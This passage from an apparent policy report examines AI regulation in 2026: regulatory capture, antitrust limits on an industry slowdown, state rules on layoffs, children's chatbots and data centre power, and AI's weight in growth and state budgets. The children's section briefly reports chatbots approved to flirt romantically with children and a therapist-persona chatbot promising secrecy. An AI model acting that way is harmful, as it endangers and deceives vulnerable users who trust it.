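Other critics accept the need for regulation but distrust the companies proposing it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. This distrust is a good reason for Congress to write the law without copying a company's draft, but it hardly justifies having no law. Schatz himself co-sponsored Warner's bill.

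### Would the proposals favour the biggest companies?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because he says it would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but startups cannot. If complying with a law cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on compliance, one with $500 million would spend 2 percent, and a startup with $20 million would spend half.

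Some provisions could also help the leaders in less obvious ways:

| Provision | How it could favour the leaders | What it could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Smaller rivals spend a larger share of revenue on them | Outsiders see confidential research and may publish bad findings |
| Government power to block models | Large firms can afford experts and lawyers to argue their case | Months of lost sales from their most valuable products |
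| A wait before a new model helps build the next | A fast-rising challenger would have to wait as well | The company with the strongest model loses the most help |
| A limit on how fast AI advances | Could preserve the current ranking | Stops leaders from moving further ahead |
| Preemption of state laws | Removes stricter state rules | Little |
| Full liability for harm | Large firms can survive a big judgment | They have the most customers and the most money to lose |

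The design of a speed limit determines which companies it favors. If every company could improve its models only at a certain rate, followers could never catch up. A ceiling on ability, like the one Altman and Brockman suggest, would stop the leader first and let others close the gap. A company trying to protect its lead should therefore prefer a limit on the rate of improvement.

Sacks is right about fixed costs, but Congress can deal with them by exempting smaller companies, as the states did for most of the duties they imposed. The government could also pay for testing or charge fees that rise with revenue.

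Amodei's most costly proposals are also hard to explain as an attempt to keep out startups. Few startups could train a frontier model anyway, and a power to block training would threaten Anthropic's main business. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that calling for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, and says the company aims to put "prudence over profit". OpenAI says it wants to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". The details of each proposal are better evidence of the companies' motives than these statements of intent.

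The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against provisions that would weaken oversight. Anthropic's October draft let the government act only against imminent catastrophe and let companies pay their own evaluators. OpenAI's proposal would deny CAISI any power to block a model, release companies from the review if CAISI ran late, and override the states' frontier laws. Startups would benefit from some of these provisions too, but the largest developers would benefit most, and the public would lose a check on them. Sacks's complaint about burdens on small firms doesn't cover this kind of capture. The charge could also apply to the administration's own approach, since the White House worked out both its private testing framework and the accord with large companies.

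### Could the companies agree to slow down without a law?

If Congress does nothing, the companies might try to agree on how quickly to release new products. But the main federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one to restrict output. A good motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

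The companies' public statements have already led to a lawsuit. Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

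The subscribers will need to show more than that executives hold similar opinions. A company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow, and executives may lawfully ask the government for regulation. A private commitment to delay particular models would be much riskier, as would the shared limits that Altman and Brockman propose if developers agreed on them without a law requiring them.

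Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both positions make sense for different kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share testing methods or warnings about an attack without restricting what they sell. But OpenAI had asked in June for "legal certainty" about sharing such information.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). An exemption could let companies fix prices or exclude rivals in the name of safety. Guidance is less risky, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't protect the companies from such suits either,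 because only Congress can create an exemption.

A statute that set the pace directly would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals. Voters could also remove the people who set the pace, which they cannot do with the heads of AI companies.

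## What have the companies promised on jobs, children and electricity, and what does the law require?

While Congress argued over frontier safety, state governments wrote binding rules on effects of AI that voters already notice, including layoffs, children's use of chatbots and household electricity bills. The companies have made promises on all three. The law comes closest to matching those on electricity, partly matches those on children, and hardly matches those on jobs.

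### What the companies have pledged on jobs

In June 2026 Anthropic promised an initial $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for research trials and evaluations of public policies. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published proposals alongside the pledge. He wants better data on jobs lost to AI, incentives that keep people employed, and "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for these mechanisms.

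Anthropic went further in October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, a CNBC report (Liu, 2026). The board can choose to add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline, which Anthropic had not disclosed. Shareholders must approve the plan. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, which lets it switch between donating to charities and paying people directly but leaves Anthropic in control of the money.

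OpenAI has been less specific. It said in June that the gains from AI should be "widely shared", and Sam Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI was among the companies exploring ways to share profits.

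Both companies, along with Amazon and Microsoft, also fund RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (Constantin, *RAISE US*, 2026). The nonprofit is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. It started with more than $500 million and will work with state governments, according to the Associated Press' *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs* (2026).

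Half a billion dollars spread over a million displaced workers would come to $500 each, though it is a large sum for a new charity. In July more than 200 economists and technology figures warned of possible "large-scale job displacement" in a public letter, and nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI signed it (Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*). If that displacement happens, the pledges will be small relative to the problem, and none of them entitles a person who loses a job to anything.

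### What employers must disclose about layoffs

American law generally lets employers lay people off, but the federal WARN Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The federal notice does not have to mention AI.

California added AI to its own version of the act when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law applies when AI or other automation replaces jobs and so causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then report the number and kinds of jobs it is cutting, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of technology. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

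Suppose an insurer with 200 people in one office lays off 60 claims handlers within a month and gives their work to an AI system. It must file the new notice. If it laid off 40 people, it would not have to file, because the law defines a mass layoff as 50 or more. It also would not have to file if it kept all 60 and stopped hiring claims handlers.

The hiring gap may be the bigger one, since a company can automate entry-level work without dismissing anybody. An earlier version of the bill required notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. It also set a much lower threshold of 25 workers and required 90 days' notice, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Legislators removed those provisions and asked the state's employment department for a report on hiring by January 2028.

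The civil penalty for failing to give notice is small. Another analysis for the California Legislature puts it at up to $500 a day, or at most $30,000 for 60 days of violation. The employer can avoid the penalty by paying the affected workers within three weeks. Workers can also sue. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that SB 951 left the penalties unchanged.

New York has tried disclosure for longer, with discouraging results. Its labour department began asking in 2025 whether AI had contributed to a layoff. A year later, no employer's notice had cited AI, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Yet across the country, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months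 of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Some of those jobs were probably in New York. Employers may exaggerate AI's role when talking to investors, to sound modern, and leave it off state forms to avoid questions from unions and regulators.

Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date for California's new notice. The act itself sets no date, so the requirement would normally start on January 1. Connecticut began requiring a similar disclosure in October 2026. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would require firms with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring (The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). In August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for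 Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). In Congress, Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed making companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, but their bill has not passed.

California went beyond disclosure in one respect. SB 947 requires an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone to have a human corroborate the decision. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

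Even perfect disclosure would not enforce the companies' pledges, because the disclosure duties fall on the employer that cuts the jobs, while the pledges come from the developers whose models may replace the workers. If Anthropic's shareholders voted down the share fund, or the sponsors of RAISE US stopped funding it, no labour department could object.

### Age limits for chatbots

Regulators' hardest cases on children have involved Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, though the company is not a frontier developer. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It described its measures as in many ways "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

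OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from how they use the service. If the system cannot determine whether a user is an adult, it applies the limits for teenagers, and an adult can then prove their age. Meta's internal documents had approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, as quoted in PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. After these documents were disclosed, Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

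All of these limits depend on knowing who is a child. Asking for a date of birth is simple, but children can easily give a false one. Checking identity documents works better but forces millions of adults to hand over sensitive records. Estimating age from behaviour avoids most of this disclosure but is sometimes wrong. A system that correctly identified 95 percent of teenagers would treat one in 20 as an adult.

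California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue to stop it and to recover at least $1,000 per violation.

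That resembles what the companies say they do, but most of the protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, and the act doesn't require the operator to find out. A company that checks users' ages carefully therefore takes on more duties than one that doesn't ask.

New York has had a companion chatbot law since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Governor Kathy Hochul has since signed another law that limits the chatbot features available to children, according to Lewis's *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (2026). Chatbot laws in several more states take effect on January 1, 2027 (AiSeek, *42 state AGs move to block sale*, 2026).

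### Investigations and lawsuits over chatbots

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a 1998 children's online privacy law that requires a parent's consent before a service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13, with fines that can exceed $50,000 per violation. The law does not cover teenagers, who are the main concern with companion chatbots. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots and limit harm to children. In those orders, the commission did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

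Families began suing AI companies before the new laws were in place. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025) a month later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the changes OpenAI was making. Many of the companies' limits for minors followed these suits, so the threat of liability was probably a major reason companies adopted them before legislation required it.

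Bonta had unusual leverage at the time. OpenAI was restructuring, and because it was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, both states' attorneys general could review the plan. They told its board this in a letter that also raised concerns about inappropriate chatbot conversations with children, as Kelley Drye's *Too much chatter* describes. The restructuring went ahead that October after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over children's safety.

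### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to Character.AI's plan to auction its platform along with its users' conversations. By their account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the sale would cover more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and would include risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only bidder the company had disclosed was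 created a day before the company picked it.

When two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a chatbot posing as a therapist said that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". Some users may have relied on such assurances. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale of the company's models as well as its data, because the company may have built the models from conversations it had no right to collect.

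Bankruptcy law gives a privacy promise some force. If a company's policy ruled out transferring personal data, the sale must either comply with that policy or be examined by an independent ombudsman and approved by a judge. In early December, Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, still subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026). The company said adult users' data would move to the buyer but the accounts and data of under-18s would not. The attorneys general had objected the week before the auction, so they probably influenced that exclusion. They were able to influence it because the company needed a judge's permission to sell, whereas a developer doesn't need a judge's permission to release a model.

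### Who pays for a data centre's power

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. First, the utility may have to build lines, substations or power stations for it, and utilities recover such costs from their customers over many years. If a utility with a million other customers spent $600 million on equipment for a data centre that never opened, each of those customers could owe $600. Second, extra demand can push up the wholesale price of power across a region, even if the data centre pays its own bill in full.

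In March 2026, President Trump and leading AI and technology companies announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to shield households from the cost of powering data centres. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that in July he widened it to 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data centre developers. Trump said bills would fall because the companies would generate more power than they needed and put the rest into the grid. Boak and Daly point out that the extra power might not keep up with rising demand.

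The pledge is voluntary, but adding the utilities made it more useful, because a technology company that promises to pay its share needs a utility to charge it that share. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more precise promise of its own, to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover the increases in consumer prices that they cause. The upgrades are invoiced, but someone would have to estimate how much of a regional price rise Anthropic's data centres caused.

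On the day of the September accord, Trump said the executives had also agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to lower energy costs, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The accord contains no such commitment.

### What utility regulators can enforce

State commissions approve the rates that most utilities charge, and some have set rules specifically for data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved such rules for the local subsidiary of American Electric Power. A new data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it has requested, for up to 12 years. A company that asked for 100 megawatts and used only 40 would pay for 85. The company must also show that it can afford the commitment, and it must pay a fee if it leaves early.

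When American Electric Power signed the White House pledge a year later, a binding rule in Ohio already covered much of what the company was promising. The rule also gave developers a reason not to request power for projects they might never build.

A 2025 Oregon law requires regulators to put data centres that use more than 20 megawatts in a separate customer class and charge them the costs they cause. A Texas law passed the same month lets the grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency, which protects households from blackouts more than from high bills.

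State rules have much less effect on wholesale prices. Ohio belongs to PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The price PJM pays power plants to be available when needed rose about ninefold between its auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Federal regulators oversee that market, so Ohio's commission cannot simply bill data centres for the rise. In July 2026 Congress was working on its own measures to stop data centres from shifting grid costs onto other customers (Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*).

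### How the rules compare

| Test | California's layoff notice | California's companion chatbot law | Ohio's data centre rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the promise | No, it requires disclosure, while the companies pledge money | Partly, since it does not require age checks | Yes for grid equipment, no for wholesale prices |
| Binds the company | It binds employers, not the developer of the AI they use | Yes | Yes |
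| Outside check | The employer judges whether AI was the cause | Yearly reports to the state from July 2027, and evidence in court | Meter readings and commission reviews |
| Order to stop or fix | None against the layoff itself | A court can order changes | The utility can refuse or cut off service |
| Penalty | Up to $500 a day, plus private suits | At least $1,000 per violation, through private suits | Minimum charges and an exit fee |

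The rules on chatbots and electricity clearly let officials stop the conduct that worries people, but California's frontier AI law and layoff law do not. The frontier AI law does carry much larger penalties than the layoff law.

### Why binding rules came sooner for some harms

Parents could tell legislators what had happened to their children and show them the chatbot conversations. Nobody can yet do that for a biological attack planned with an AI model. Visible harm is a strong motive for legislation, but laws prompted by it come after people have been hurt. Garcia's son died in February 2024, almost two years before SB 243 took effect, and a similar delay after a catastrophe would be much worse.

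Existing institutions probably mattered more for electricity. For over a century, utility commissions have decided who pays for power lines, and they could set rates for data centres without understanding how language models work. They can also measure what they regulate, because meters record how much power a data centre uses, whereas a frontier safety agency would first have to work out how to measure the danger.

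Voters add to this pressure. People see their electricity bill every month, and Boak and Daly describe data centres as a "lightning rod" before the midterm elections, with concern in both parties. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also left states more room on these subjects than on others. It asked for a federal law to displace many state AI laws, but told officials not to propose displacing state rules on child safety or most of those on data centre infrastructure.

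Jobs don't fit this explanation well. Laid-off workers are easy to find, every state has a labour department, and 71 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next two years, as Liu reports. Yet the main legal response so far is a form to fill in. One reason is that the causes of layoffs are hard to separate. A company may cut staff because of both weak sales and new software, and may not know which mattered more. The other reason is who would bear the cost. Ohio's rate applies to a few dozen very large customers, but a strict layoff rule would apply to thousands of ordinary employers, many of which have never built an AI model and are represented by a chamber of commerce.

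## How much do the economy and public budgets depend on AI?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice the rate of the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency had first estimated 3.4 percent. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software. AI probably accounts for about a third of recent national growth, but some state and local budgets depend on it much more.

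### The size of the investment

Large technology companies planned to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres and advanced chips in 2026, Mugglehead reports. That equals about 2 percent of annual national output, although some of the money goes to sites abroad. Company totals are a rough guide to AI spending. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. However, companies increasingly lease data centres, which their own investment figures can miss.

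Official statistics have no separate line for AI, so economists add up categories such as computers, software, data centre buildings and power facilities, all of which include some spending unrelated to AI. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, according to the first official estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter and software investment at 9.6 percent.

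### From investment to growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. If an American company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import, so the server adds nothing to American GDP. The American-built data centre around it does add to GDP.

A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If investment in computers were 1 percent of GDP and grew by 40 percent, it would contribute 0.4 percentage points. If companies bought the same amount the next year, the contribution would be zero, even though spending was still at its peak.

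Federal Reserve staff estimates, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), show how much imports reduce AI's contribution to GDP. The growth rate for late 2025 comes from Brown's more recent figures.

| Percentage points, at an annual rate | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment before imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
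| AI-related investment after imports | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Growth of the whole economy | 0.2 | 2.1 |

In early 2026, AI-related investment accounted for 56 percent of economic growth before subtracting imports and 35 percent after. In late 2025, its contribution before subtracting imports was almost four times the growth of the entire economy, but a share of growth is not very informative when growth is close to zero, as it was then.

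AI-related imports will probably remain important for some time. They made up 23 percent of all U.S. imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, and the Trump administration has shielded many of them from its broad tariffs. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, compare the AI boom to earlier periods of rapid technical progress, when companies had to keep buying each new generation of equipment to benefit from the advances.

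### Why estimates run from zero to 92 percent

In the most famous estimate, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. The Richmond Fed later described this as the share due to "AI investments", but Furman's category also includes medical instruments and photocopiers. His calculation also didn't subtract imports, and the rest of the economy was weak at the time. At the other extreme, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. Gizmodo reports both estimates, along with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's estimate of 39 percent for the third quarter of that year.

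Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, estimates that AI accounted for about a third of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The share varies with the definition. The broadest category of technology investment accounted for 50 percent of growth, while computers and software alone accounted for 44 percent, or 36 percent after subtracting net imports. Knightley thinks even this last figure is slightly too high because some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

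The Federal Reserve staff's estimate of 35 percent for early 2026 is close to that, though the method and period were different. Both estimates depend on assumptions about which software and computers to count, so their agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove them right. No comparable estimate exists yet for the third quarter. Before the government revised growth up to 4.3 percent, the economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that imports again made AI's net contribution "more modest" and that inventories explained most of the improvement on the previous quarter.

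### What growth would have been without AI

Without AI, the economy would probably have grown by more than the 1.4 percent left after subtracting 0.73 from 2.1, because builders, electricians and lenders would have put some of their time and money into other work. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in parts of the country cannot get construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, which makes equipment more expensive for every other business.

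Housing may have suffered too. It shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres crowded it out. Knightley attributes the decline more to mortgage rates and high house prices. Some analysts think AI borrowing has pushed up interest rates, but Baker doubts this and suggests investors may just expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher.

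If AI did displace other investment, growth without it would have been higher than 1.4 percent. But simple subtraction also leaves out spending by people who have grown richer from AI shares, and any gains from using the technology at work. Soto and colleagues find productivity gains in experiments but no clear gains yet across the economy. These factors have opposite effects on the estimate and nobody has measured all of them, so the net contribution could overstate or understate what AI has added.

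### Share prices and household spending

At the end of 2025, seven technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Not all of that value comes from AI, but most of the seven sell chips or computing power for AI, or spend heavily on both.

These companies also own, supply and buy from the frontier developers. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* puts the sale at about $68.5 billion and ranks it behind SpaceX's offering in June. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies had agreed to buy $26 billion of the shares, more than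 a third of the offering. Amazon and Google already held stakes worth more than $100 billion each, and both supply Anthropic with computing power. If Anthropic's business disappointed, they could lose orders from a large customer as well as money on their shares.

This affects households through their savings. Knightley calculates that their financial assets rose by $33 trillion between late 2022 and mid-2026. If households spent 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, they would spend about $500 billion more over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year (0.44 percent of GDP). Some of the $33 trillion had nothing to do with AI, so this estimate may overstate AI's effect. But Knightley assumes that households spend the 1.5 cents only once. If they spent it every year, the effect would eventually be more than three times as large.

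A fall in share prices would reduce spending most among wealthy households, because the top fifth of households by income hold 72 percent of American wealth. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth merely kept pace with inflation in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. That is close to the net contribution of AI investment to growth in the first quarter.

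### Borrowing and financial warnings

Technology companies paid for the early part of the boom mostly from their profits, but they and their partners now borrow more. In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to own a data centre in Louisiana that Meta will rent. The project will cost about $27 billion and relies mainly on debt. Debt makes a slump more dangerous for everyone else because the losses don't fall only on shareholders. If a data centre developer can't repay its loans, its lenders also lose money and may lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

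The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, called pressure on asset valuations elevated. Its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* summarises a survey that spring of 20 people at banks, funds and other firms. They worried most about war and oil prices, but also mentioned AI share prices and debt-financed investment. The Federal Reserve did not endorse their views. By November, according to the Milwaukee Sun, investors feared that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data centre developers.

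Foreign institutions had given similar warnings a year earlier. In October 2025 the Bank of England said the risk of a "sharp market correction" had increased and singled out technology companies focused on AI. The same month, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years before. No such crash had come by the time Anthropic sold its shares, so anyone who sold everything in October 2025 missed more than a year of gains. Neither institution had predicted a date, however, so the delay does not make their warnings wrong.

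### California's income tax

California's tax revenue depends partly on AI share prices because many technology workers receive part of their pay in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that their employer hands over in instalments. The state taxes each instalment as ordinary income, valued at the share price on the day the worker receives it. At a 10 percent tax rate, a worker who receives 1,000 shares worth $200 each would owe the state $20,000 on that $200,000 of income. If the price halved before the shares arrived, the worker would owe $10,000.

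In December 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* estimated that the state was collecting about $14 billion a year in income tax withheld from stock pay at ten large technology companies. That is 13 percent of all income tax withheld from pay, and it accounted for almost 40 percent of the growth in withholding so far that year. Withholding supplies about 70 percent of the state's income tax, so stock pay at these ten companies provides roughly 9 percent of the total.

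The $14 billion excludes Anthropic. The same office estimates that Anthropic's stock offering alone added roughly $1 billion to the state's November withholding (Sisney, 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*). Later offerings may bring in less than people expect. *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives several reasons, including pay schemes that trigger the tax before a company goes public and wealthy shareholders who borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

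If share prices halved, California would lose about $7 billion a year in taxes on the ten companies' stock pay. The total loss in a crash would be much larger, because bonuses and investment gains would also fall. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that tax withholding in late 2022 was almost $3 billion lower than a year earlier, and that stock pay at the largest technology companies explained only a small part of the drop.

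The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) says the stock market boom appears to be a speculative bubble. Its main forecast is deliberately cautious and still shows a $2 billion deficit for California at the end of the 2027–28 budget year. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that the office expects annual deficits of $15 billion by the following year, or $35 billion if the market crashes during 2027. California's reserves could not cover the larger deficit, and the state would almost certainly have to raise taxes or cut services within a couple of years. The budget that Governor Newsom signed in June relied on AI revenue to delay major cuts to healthcare.

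These figures measure California's dependence on the stock market as a whole, and AI is currently the main reason share prices are high, but not the only one. The figures also include the $15 billion deficit, which AI did not cause. The state would face that deficit even without a crash, because it has committed to more spending than its taxes can support.

### Property tax and tax exemptions

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and it taxes both the buildings and the computers inside them. In December 2024 Virginia's legislative audit commission studied five localities with established data centre industries. Data centres' share of local revenue ranged from less than 1 percent to 31 percent in Loudoun. The money pays for schools and lets the county keep taxes on homes lower.

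Property tax revenue is usually steadier than revenue that depends on share prices, but computers lose their taxable value within a few years. To maintain its revenue, Loudoun therefore needs data centre operators to keep replacing old machines or adding new ones. A slump in AI investment would reduce Loudoun's revenue gradually, while a stock market crash could affect California's within weeks.

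State governments have often given up revenue to attract data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data centres $928 million in the 2023 budget year, according to the state's audit commission. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, reported in April 2025 that Texas expected to forgo about $1 billion that year. Supporters of the exemptions argue that many data centres would otherwise go to another state, which would make the true loss smaller. A state that does not tax servers also loses less revenue when companies buy fewer of them. In Virginia, a slowdown would hurt Loudoun County's budget more directly than the state's.

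### What a safety rule might cost

A rule on testing new models would cost the economy far less than a collapse of the AI boom. Senator Warner's bill, for example, includes a 45-day review. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month. If a new model would have raised its sales by a fifth and the review delayed it by the full 45 days, Anthropic would lose or postpone about $1.1 billion in sales, or 0.003 percent of annual national output. Meanwhile, it would keep selling its existing models, and the data centres that run them would stay open.

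The next table compares that delay with larger shocks. The first four rows are illustrations based on the figures above, not forecasts.

| Event | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A 45-day delay to one important Anthropic model | $1.1 billion in sales, some of it only postponed |
| AI investment and related imports grow a tenth more slowly than in early 2026 | 0.07 points of growth |
| AI investment and related imports stop growing | 0.73 points of growth |
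| AI investment and related imports shrink as fast as they had been growing | Almost 1.5 points of growth |
| Household wealth stays flat for a year | About two-thirds of a point of growth |
| The stock market crashes during 2027 | About $20 billion a year added to California's deficit |

Stricter rules would fall somewhere in between. If a law limited how fast the whole industry could improve its models, investors might expect lower profits and postpone some data centres. Other rules could increase demand for computing power, as OpenAI's expanded monitoring did.

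The evidence from 2026 is limited. OpenAI's first pause, and most of its second, fell in the third quarter, when national growth almost doubled and investment in computers surged. This shows only that one company can stop some of its training for a few weeks without visible damage to the economy. About two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78. Investors may have thought new regulation would do little harm to its business, or doubted that Congress would pass any.

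Regulation would be most costly if a modest rule frightened already nervous investors. In an overpriced market, a new law could set off a fall in prices, but so could higher interest rates or one bad set of results from Nvidia. The law would then bring forward a loss that was probably coming anyway, but the officials who passed it would still get much of the blame.

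## How could economic dependence weaken regulation?

An industry's economic importance can sway officials by itself or through lobbying, contracts, advice and campaign money. Theories of business power differ on which of these influences matters most and whether voters can overcome them.

### Fear of losing investment

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, explained in "The Market as Prison" (1982) how business can restrain a government without lobbying it. Suppose a state plans a strict rule on AI developers. Each company expects lower profits and decides to build its next data centre elsewhere or not at all. Construction workers lose jobs, tax revenue falls and voters blame the governor. A governor who foresees this may never propose the rule.

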